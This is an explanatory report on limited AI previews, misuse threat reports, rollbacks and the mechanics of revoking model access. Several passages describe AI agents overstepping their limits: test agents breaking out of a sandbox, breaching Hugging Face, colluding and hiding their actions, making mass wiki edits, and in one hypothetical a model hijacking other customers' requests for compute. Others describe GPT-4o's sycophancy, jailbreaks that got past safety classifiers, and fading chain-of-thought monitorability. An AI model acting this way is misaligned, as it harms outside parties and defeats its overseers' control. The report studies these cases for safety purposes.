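*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) showed that a forecast can be far too low if a rare kind of query is absent from the sample, because the fitted line then describes only the common kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven, the forecast was lower than the highest probability they found in the larger set.

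Schwarzer and Niekum also ran an experiment that closely resembles a preview with friendly testers. A model had to keep a password secret when given prompts designed to extract it. When they drew the sample from only the mildest family of prompts and tested the forecast on the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training the model so that its risks followed the line more closely greatly reduced the error, even with the mild sample. However, the training required examples of the harsher prompts, so a developer would still have to find out what attackers do. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

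In other 2026 work, Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking it repeatedly would need. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and then reweight the results to estimate the rate for the normal model. The method requires the model's weights, so the developer of a hosted model can use it but outsiders can't.

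The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only prompts and responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, explores similar prompts and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive steps gives the probability of the rare event. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts are constructed mathematically, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Better statistical methods can estimate p more precisely for a given set of prompts, but someone still has to choose prompts that resemble what people will send.

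### How long, and with whom?

A developer can find many of the more common problems before giving anyone access. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. They report that their estimates of how often models would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though one was 21 times too low. The method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it simulates only a single reply. Old conversations also can't show what people will attempt once a model has new abilities. Preview users are therefore most useful for finding problems in long tasks and new kinds of work.

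For accidental problems, a preview needs to last roughly 3/(p × d × u) days plus the time that harm takes to show, where p is the chance of the problem per relevant use, d is the fraction of cases that reviewers notice, and u is the number of relevant uses per day. A developer first has to decide what p it needs to detect, based on how bad the problem would be. Increasing d from one in ten to one in two cuts the first term to a fifth, so better reporting may take fewer resources than a longer preview. For a fixed number of uses, it is usually better to spread them over more people with more varied work, as long as each person stays long enough to do the tasks that matter.

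The length of a preview meant to give defenders a head start has to be calculated differently. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of Mythos Preview as a game between the developer, defenders and attackers, and estimates that the best period of exclusive access for defenders is about 168 days. That figure depends on how quickly defenders can find and fix flaws relative to attackers, so it doesn't measure how much use a developer must see before trusting the model. By coincidence, 168 days would be just long enough in the two-week example for reviewers who notice one case in ten to find the 1-in-100,000 problem.

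For misuse, the preview needs skilled testers hired to attack the model. They should be free to retry and reword their requests thousands of times, and the developer should count their attempts separately from ordinary use. Their access can be short and closely watched, since its purpose is to produce attacks for study. The developer can then use the near-misses to make a forecast using the method of Jones and colleagues, though the forecast won't cover attackers who use methods the testers never thought of.

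Widening access in steps can close part of the remaining gap. If the developer in the example followed its first two weeks with another two weeks and 10,000 testers, reviewers who notice one case in ten would have about a 94% chance of seeing the problem in the second stage. By the end of that stage, the problem would have occurred about 31 times across both stages, compared with 100 times a day in general release. The larger group would probably also include a few people with bad intentions, so the developer would need to be able to revoke their access quickly.

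## What have previews and early releases revealed in practice?

Most of the problems that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported since 2025 emerged after general release or during internal work. Limited previews revealed more in 2020–2022, when OpenAI learned several useful things from small groups of users.

### OpenAI's early previews

In April 2022 OpenAI gave a limited number of trusted users a preview of DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that they had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. Fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Confirmed violations therefore made up at most about 1 in 6,700 downloaded or shared images,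 which would be about 450 images if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million.

These figures include only what OpenAI caught, so the true rate could have been higher. OpenAI had asked users not to share realistic images with faces. That request probably limited harm during the preview, but it also left OpenAI with less evidence of what people would do with such images once they could share them freely.

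Early users of the preview also flagged biased images, a problem that had nothing to do with bad intentions. OpenAI used their reports in developing and testing a change that made the people in DALL·E 2's pictures more diverse.

OpenAI then admitted up to 1,000 new users a week, opened a paid beta in July and dropped the waiting list in September. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI (2022), so about a day and a half of use produced as many images as the whole first month. The preview worked as it should in that OpenAI used the intervening months to strengthen its filters.

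OpenAI's record with GPT-3 is longer but harder to interpret. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It admitted that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy. The count of actors covers nearly two years, from the private beta to open sign-up, so it can't show how much the small early group revealed.

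OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long texts by hand. In a small pilot study of longer answers, it found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. It came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading material were the bigger danger. A small trial is well suited to testing a specific restriction like this because the developer already knows what to measure.

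### Misuse in the threat reports of 2025 and 2026

Both companies now publish threat reports describing selected cases of misuse and the company's response. Most of the cases involve models that anyone can use, so they are evidence about general release rather than previews. They also show how well a developer can monitor a hosted model.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. Advertisements for a fake dating service led them to a chatbot posing as a receptionist. Scammers using ChatGPT then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. It estimates that the scam was defrauding hundreds of people a month, although its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't explain how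 it found the accounts or when the scam began, so readers can't tell how many people lost money before the ban.

In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned a great deal about the operation and banned the user's account, but neither the refusal nor the ban stopped the operation.

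In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. About 67% of the account holders used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

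This probably reflects a real increase in dangerous use, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample leaves out people who revealed little about what they were doing.

Some of the most dangerous users were hard to identify by the range of their activity. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers had Claude carry out much of the operation and broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so counting techniques would not have revealed what made it unusual.

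Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists some of them.

| Case | Who noticed | How long it ran | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Outside researchers, who sent a tip | Not stated | One account and the organisation behind it |
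| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | OpenAI, which sent a tip | Not stated | One account and the organisation behind it |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic's investigators | Probably at least 11 weeks | One account and the agency |
| Software for a Russian attack-drone swarm | Anthropic's investigators | At most about 15 weeks | Accounts linked to the group |
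| Hacking of European political organisations | Not stated | A month | Not stated |
| Bird flu research from a region Anthropic doesn't serve | Not stated | Several weeks | The researcher's access |
| Chikungunya virus research through a reseller | A safety classifier, which blocked a request | Not stated | All linked accounts |

Influence operations are one category for which Anthropic gives full details. It found seven of the nine operations in the report through its own detection systems or investigations, and the other two through outside tips.

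The report gives much less information about how quickly Anthropic acted. The figure of 11 weeks for the fake news sites is an inference, because the report covers only operations that Anthropic stopped from December onwards, and the sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025. By the same reasoning, Anthropic acted too late against a former editor at a Russian state outlet, who had spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic removed the account at least two months after the vote.

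A ban can also come after the user has gained most of the benefit. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million phone SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the platform, which runs on local equipment with local AI models. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. In the chikungunya case, the reseller regained access within days.

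Anthropic's argument for restricting its strongest models rests partly on misuse of models it had already released widely. In two of the biology cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the safety classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to do so because the same work can produce painkillers and other drugs. From the biology cases, Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell good intentions from bad in such technical work, and that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities.

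### A public test of Anthropic's safety classifiers

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by safety classifiers. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it worked on all eight without major changes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

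Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. A five-day test would therefore have ended with nobody getting through all eight questions, even though the system had a serious weakness.

Money, as well as time, may have affected the outcome. On the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get the model to answer all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four successful participants $55,000 in total.

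In an earlier closed test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. This is compatible with the public test, which produced one in 3,700 hours, because by the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without a success still allows for a rate of about one every 1,000 hours. The closed test also used a prototype that was more restrictive than the public version and refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

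The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. With a live product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

Even so, the test found a weakness before Anthropic had built the method into its products. Anthropic then moved to invitation-only testing, and on 22 May 2025 it announced a new bug bounty on the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4, then its latest model (Anthropic, 2025). The earlier test is the clearest success for a short trial among the cases here, and it depended on recruiting people who wanted to break the system.

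### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and made it much too eager to please, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users noticed ChatGPT praising almost any idea they put to it and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

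The cause was how OpenAI trained the update. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

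Before OpenAI launched the update, the results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users who received the new version with those of other users. The users given the new version seemed to like it.

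Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, warned that this one felt slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Events then moved quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
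- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the release.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began a rollback, which means replacing a released version with an earlier one.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** The rollback finished after about 24 hours. OpenAI had taken it slowly to keep the service stable.

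OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem and five to remove it. It could move this fast because it still had the previous version and few people had yet built anything around the new one. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the changes to be subtle, but users noticed them.

A longer trial probably wouldn't have helped. The problem was common, so even the small test group must have seen it many times. In the detection formula, p was high but d, the fraction of cases that someone recognises as a problem, was very low. A flattering answer could even count as a success in the A/B test if the user liked it, so adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

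OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also proposed an optional "alpha" phase, a preview in the usual sense, for users who want to give direct feedback. This should work better than the A/B test if OpenAI asks volunteers what seems wrong with the model as well as whether they like it.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

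In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and breached part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day, according to SiliconANGLE.

On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI disclosed in its report that agents had also broken into its own systems during internal tests. Some agents had worked together, and some had tried to hide their actions, according to *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

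Another case took much longer to become public. OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. Outside researchers documented the edits in early September, about 16 weeks after they began. OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it had chosen not to disclose the case because it resembled others it had already described.

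The difference in speed came from how OpenAI classified the two incidents. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures, and the wiki edits as misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and it promised to publish a framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. The distinction is a poor reason for keeping the case quiet, because the wiki's owners were affected regardless of how OpenAI classified it.

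The Hugging Face breach and the break-ins at OpenAI happened during internal tests. OpenAI likened the wiki edits to the behaviour of its internal coding agents, which suggests that the edits also came from its own work rather than a customer's. If so, limiting customers' access would not have prevented any of these incidents. A preview would not have revealed the problem earlier either, since internal testing normally comes first. Outsiders can be harmed during internal testing, before they have any access to the model.

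METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI, keeps a public list of cases in which agents misbehaved, titled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of these incidents, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to some extent to conceal this. In five, its actions could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could catch every incident on the list. This conclusion is somewhat circular, because an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would probably not be on the list.

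Monitoring may also become harder. Developers often look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. According to Fortune, OpenAI found that the chain of thought of Astra, a model it was releasing in September, revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

### What did Anthropic learn from Mythos Preview?

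Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before Project Glasswing began. Because the model seemed unusually capable, Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether it was likely to damage internal systems, a kind of review it had never held before. An early version passed, and wide internal use began on 24 February. Several weeks of ordinary work then revealed problems that the review had not. Anthropic reported in the system card that it had discovered problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally, and that early versions had taken reckless actions on rare occasions.

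Anthropic published the system card on the day Glasswing launched, so the card could not include anything partners later learned under the programme.

The partners' job was to find flaws in software, and they had much less reason to look for flaws in the model. None of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Mythos models, and the company had seen no attempts to distil them. But a vetted group's behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same access.

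Anthropic knew about the model's hacking ability before the first partner joined, so the two months between Glasswing's launch and Fable's release were probably more useful for building safeguards than for learning what they had to block.

### How far can these cases be compared?

General release produces far more use than a preview, so it would lead to more discoveries even if each hour of a preview were more informative. A higher count after release therefore doesn't show that previews are bad at finding problems. A fair comparison would need the amount of use behind each discovery. OpenAI published something close to this for DALL·E 2, as did Anthropic for its classifier test. The threat reports give numbers of accounts and victims, but not how much ordinary use the company had to search to find them.

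No developer in these cases gave one group a preview and another group the same model without a preview. The GPT-4o trial did have a comparison group, but OpenAI used it mainly to measure what users liked. A better trial would be fairly cheap. OpenAI could have asked reviewers to compare unlabeled answers from the old and new versions and mark any that encouraged a delusion or a reckless plan. The flattery was so common that a few hundred pairs of answers might have revealed it.

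Developers also decide what to publish. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, and it acknowledges they are not typical. A company may be more willing to publicise cases its monitoring caught than those it missed. The wiki case became public despite OpenAI's silence because the agents had left thousands of edits on a website that anyone could inspect. Outsiders could not see the bird flu researcher's conversations with Claude, so that case became public only because Anthropic chose to report it.

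## What does a developer actually do to withdraw access?

After finding a problem with a model, a developer still has to make its servers refuse requests. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a procedure for doing this, based largely on how companies respond to computer break-ins. The procedure covers only hosted models.

### One withdrawal, from first report to repair

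O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency involving a model that has been on public sale for a week. A user asks it to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the instance (running copy) working on the drug intercepts other customers' requests, replaces them with pieces of its own project and reads the answers. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests get answers unrelated to what the customer asked. Over the next hour, the share rises to about 30%.

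Customers can mark answers as unsatisfactory, and an automatic limit closes the API to all but a few essential users if the marked share passes 3%. Whether this works depends on whether the developer counts all answers or only those that people see. People see only about a tenth of the unrelated answers, because software consumes the rest. If the developer counts all answers, people could complain about at most 1.5% of them at the 15% stage, which is under the limit. At the 30% stage, complaints could just reach 3% if every affected user complained. If the developer counts only answers that people see, the limit would trip in the first hour even if just one affected user in four complained.

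Staff then have to judge whether the alert is real, a false alarm, or an approved activity such as a penetration test. In the story, the essential users are still getting unrelated answers, and the team notices that they are all about biology. A few customers confirm that they never asked about biology. By 5 a.m. the team has concluded that someone has hacked the service, but it doesn't yet know that the model did it.

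The earlier, partial cut-off left the model running for essential users, and the hacking continued. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team leader orders an emergency shutdown without them, as the company's response plan allows.

The technical work usually starts at the gateway, the software that receives every request. It checks the API key, looks up which models the customer may use and passes the request to a machine holding the weights. Staff can cut off one customer by cancelling the key or the customer's permission to use the model, or cut off everyone by removing the model from the gateway's list of destinations, so that any request naming it returns an error.

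Cloud partners need the same instruction, because a customer who reaches a model through Amazon or Microsoft typically signs in with that company's credentials and sends requests through its gateway. Cancelling keys at the developer's own gateway does not cut off that customer. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of who hosts each model and who has its weights, and to agree on procedures with those partners in advance.

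Blocking new requests doesn't necessarily stop work that has already begun. A long answer may continue to its end, and queued jobs may still be waiting, so staff have to cancel these separately. An agent calls the model at each step, so it can't plan anything further once the gateway blocks those calls. But a program that the agent started on a customer's computer can keep running without the model. The agent may also have passwords for email or cloud accounts, which only the customer or those services can revoke.

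Users then need a replacement, which could be an earlier version, a different model, ordinary software or human staff. Rollback is quick if the earlier version is still available, but that version may have the same fault. In the antiviral story, the company refuses to bring back any older model until it has checked whether that model could do the same thing.

After containing an incident to limit further damage, a developer has to fix the cause, which is called remediation. It can disable the account of someone designing a pathogen in moments, but retraining the model so that it won't help the next person takes much longer. The developer also has to check that the retraining hasn't caused new faults. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved. They also warn that contracts promising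 a minimum level of service could push a company to restore a dangerous model too soon, and suggest that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies.

### Choosing something short of shutdown

*Deployment corrections* groups the available measures into five types. The right-hand column gives the kind of problem that each seems to suit best.

| Restriction | Examples | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
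| Users | Block an account or group, or admit only an approved list | Misuse by people the developer can identify |
| Frequency | Cap prompts per hour, total users or applications | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass disinformation |
| Abilities | Filter answers, switch off fine-tuning, limit how independently the model acts | Danger from one separable ability |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, remove web browsing and other tools | A flaw that matters mainly in certain settings |
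| Shutdown | Remove the model from sale, cut its power, delete it, or forbid its return without independent review | A severe fault that staff can't locate or contain |

Developers can combine these measures. In another hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that people are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other controls.

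A cap would be much less useful against someone who needs only one answer. If the first reply contains a workable recipe for a pathogen, it hardly matters that the user must wait an hour for the next. The developer then needs an automated filter that acts before the answer leaves the server, because no human could decide quickly enough.

An approved list has a weakness too, because attackers may be able to get into the accounts on it. In a third case, attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters, and the company's own model gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but the leaked model is good enough at hacking to help attackers take over those accounts, so the company removes its own model for everyone.

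*Deployment corrections* mostly gives advice on preparation. Developers should work out how their models could cause a catastrophe and write down what evidence would trigger each response. For biological weapons, one suggested trigger is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff would then call an emergency meeting and decide whether to restrict the model to safety-critical users and move everyone else to its predecessor. The written plan should also say who can make each decision, including when senior people are unavailable, and staff should practise it.

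The triggers can't all be sensitive. Staff learn to ignore alerts when false alarms are frequent, and each unnecessary shutdown costs customers money. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown. That seems right for most faults, but shutdown may then come late in a crisis that starts quietly. They also note that security teams sometimes leave an intruder connected for a while to learn who they are and what they want. Waiting would be much riskier with a model that can produce something catastrophic in one reply.

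### What companies say they can do

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed companies about emergency measures for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked whether they could return a deployed model to a previous version worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they had tested this in the past year. It also asked about quick restrictions on a model's abilities, live drills, a written plan with a named commander and round-the-clock staffing, and emergency contacts in government.

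OpenAI didn't select any of the specific options. It wrote that it can rapidly roll back models globally and restrict what they can do, and that it has response plans and on-call staff. As evidence it cited the GPT-4o rollback, which was deliberately slow and took twice the survey's 12-hour limit. That rollback happened more than a year before the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. OpenAI has therefore shown that it can roll back a model globally, but not that it can do so within 12 hours or has practised recently. It had given the Future of Life Institute nearly the same statement for the previous edition.

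Anthropic also chose "other" and linked to its policies. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had every measure on the list, including a tested 12-hour rollback and a live drill. That is the fullest answer, but outsiders can't check it against a safety framework because Z.ai hasn't published one. Z.ai also publishes the weights of many of its models, and a rollback doesn't affect copies that people have downloaded. There are no published answers to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

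METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine general safety policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. To act on these conditions, a company also needs people and software that can carry out a decision to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' policies and found many commitments too vague for a reader to judge whether the planned responses are adequate. A company that adopted the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

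The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wrote in May that the field was still in the early stages of developing ways to share information, report incidents and respond to them. It argued that people often confuse these tasks, which can lead to arrangements that do none of them well. For example, a company may file a thorough report on an incident it had no means of stopping. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. Such reports are useful to regulators, but the process is far too slow to warn cloud partners.

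After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its own maker. Scott reports in a news brief, *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, that OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mainly because it had paused some work and described how. Anthropic and Meta came last, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had a plan. A developer without a public plan would be "winging it", according to Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher.

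That goes a little too far, since a company can keep a good plan private. Anthropic scored poorly even though it had taken two models offline for all customers in June. Containing a rogue model is also harder than refusing customers' requests, because the model may be running inside the developer's own network. And companies have a legal reason to stay vague. Scott recounts that a lawyer told TechCrunch that breaking a specific promise could lead to a claim of deceptive marketing. The grades are better evidence of what outsiders can verify than of how quickly each company could act.

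One of OpenAI's new rules calls for alerts within 30 minutes and requires teams to pause the activity if they can't quickly rule out a real incident. Under most shutdown procedures, the model instead keeps running until someone is convinced there is a problem.

### Expiry, revocation and the delay after cancelling a key

A system "fails closed" if it refuses access when something breaks or nobody acts, and "fails open" if it keeps allowing access. Expiry fails closed, but revocation fails open because a long-lived API key keeps working until its cancellation reaches every server that might accept it.

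A cancelled key may keep working for a while because a busy gateway may not check the central database for every request. Suppose each server stores the result of a successful check for five minutes. If staff delete the key just after a check, that server will accept it for almost five more minutes, and an agent sending two requests a second could get about 600 more answers. Designers must also decide in advance whether a server that loses contact with the database should keep using its stored results or refuse all requests.

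Many systems instead use a signed token, a short piece of data that records who the user is, what they may do and when the permission ends. The issuer adds a digital signature, which any server can check without contacting the database. This is fast, but the signature stays valid after the issuer decides to withdraw access, so the token works until it expires unless the servers also check a list of cancelled tokens. If tokens last 15 minutes, a user keeps access for at most 15 minutes after the decision to cut them off, and for 7.5 minutes on average if the decision comes at a random moment.

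For a long-lived key, the longest delay is roughly:

time for the cancellation to reach the servers + time for which servers trust an earlier check

A signed token with no cancellation list keeps working until it expires. A developer can cancel a token at once where possible and rely on its expiry if a server misses the cancellation message.

A developer can easily measure these delays by creating test keys, sending a steady stream of requests through each region and cloud partner, deleting the keys and recording the last request that succeeds. The slowest route matters more than the average, since an attacker can try every route. The Future of Life Institute's survey covered how fast companies could roll back a model, but not how long a deleted key keeps working. A company could meet the 12-hour standard and still be slow to remove a single dangerous user.

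Short-lived credentials don't by themselves make anyone reconsider a customer's access. Software normally renews them, and if it renews every account that nobody has blocked, customers still keep their access when reviewers do nothing. In the Cyber Verification Program's Defense Access tier, for example, an approved organisation whose seven-day key expires can create another. Renewal would have to depend on a new decision for access to lapse without reviewers acting, such as a reviewer approving the customer again every three months.

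If the system fails closed and the renewal service breaks down, every customer with a 15-minute token loses access within 15 minutes, including a hospital that has done nothing wrong. A one-day token would survive most outages, but it could also give a misuser another day of access. The developer could give safety-critical customers longer tokens and accept a slower cut-off for them, or require them to have a fallback. Long-running jobs need their own rule, because a server that checks the credential only at the start may let a job continue for hours after the credential has expired.

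### Can weights on a customer's own computer expire?

Shevlane doubted that developers could control a model on someone else's computer, and a simple signed licence with an expiry date shows why this is difficult. The program that runs the model checks the licence's signature and date, and won't start if the licence has expired. The customer can't forge a new licence without the developer's secret signing key, but may be able to set the computer's clock back or remove the check from the program.

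A stronger design encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key away from the customer:

1. The customer's machine has a protected processor, which isolates a program and its data even from the machine's owner.
2. The processor sends the developer a signed statement of what hardware and software it is running.
3. If the developer approves, its licence server sends a decryption key that only the protected program can use.
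4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and answers requests.
5. It must contact the licence server again before a deadline, or it erases the key and stops.

The main components exist. Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered a protected mode since the H100, and cloud companies rent out machines that use it. But security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors made by Intel and AMD, sometimes by attaching equipment to a machine they physically controlled. A customer that keeps the hardware in its own building can try this for as long as it likes. The design therefore looks more promising for a cloud partner, which has a reputation to lose, than for an untrusted customer.

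Withdrawing access this way works only if the weights never leave the protected area in readable form, because anyone with an unencrypted copy can load it into a compatible program that has no licence check. The developer also has to encrypt the weights from the start, since encrypting the official file later doesn't affect copies people already have. Many developers have reason to encrypt weights anyway. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes encryption among its protections for unreleased weights, along with limits on staff access.

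### Resellers, private data and named models

A developer may not know whom it will affect by cancelling a key, because a reseller or an app may send thousands of people's requests through one account. Cancelling the account cuts off everyone who uses it, while leaving it open means relying on the reseller to find and remove the misuser. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers require such businesses to verify their customers and share data about them. A developer could also require a separate, anonymous identifier for each end user, so that it could block one without learning the person's name. That works only if the reseller assigns the identifiers honestly and stops blocked users from opening new accounts.

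Some customers have zero data retention or keep their logs in their own cloud storage. The developer can cut them off as easily as anyone else, but it may have to decide whether to do so without reading what they did. It might see that a classifier blocked 40 requests from a bank, but not whether an intruder sent them or the bank's security team was testing its defences. Afterwards, it may be unable to work out what a misuser obtained before the cut-off. A sensible compromise would often be to restrict the suspicious activity temporarily and restore full access once the customer has explained the requests. If the bank itself is the suspect, the developer would need evidence from elsewhere.

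Developers will also sometimes withdraw access by mistake. According to Scott, several vetted security researchers, all outside the United States and Europe, suddenly lost access to a tier of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI called it a technical error and told them to verify their identities again. Even a short loss of access could do real harm when someone is responding to an attack, so developers that can withdraw access quickly also need a quick appeals process.

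Removing a whole model is harder when products depend on it, because their requests usually name the model and return errors once it is gone. The developer can redirect the requests to another model, but the replacement may format its answers differently or be less reliable on a task that the customer tuned for the original. A writing app could probably tolerate that, but a medical product might need new testing before anyone should trust it.

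Customers also stay on old versions, so releasing a safer successor removes only part of the risk. Scott reports that Claude Opus 4.6 received roughly 1.17 million API requests on a single day in August 2026, although Anthropic had newer models by then. Opus 4.6 was also available through Amazon and Microsoft. If a serious fault affected several generations of a model, the developer would have to find and remove each one from every platform.

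O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to withdraw models as more products come to depend on them. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had begun producing offensive posts, and in 2022, Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to build on it.

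## What happened when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut down in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide, three days after it went on sale, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. The case is good evidence that a developer can switch off a popular model. It is weak evidence that one would do so voluntarily, because Anthropic was obeying a government order it thought was mistaken.

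### From launch to shutdown

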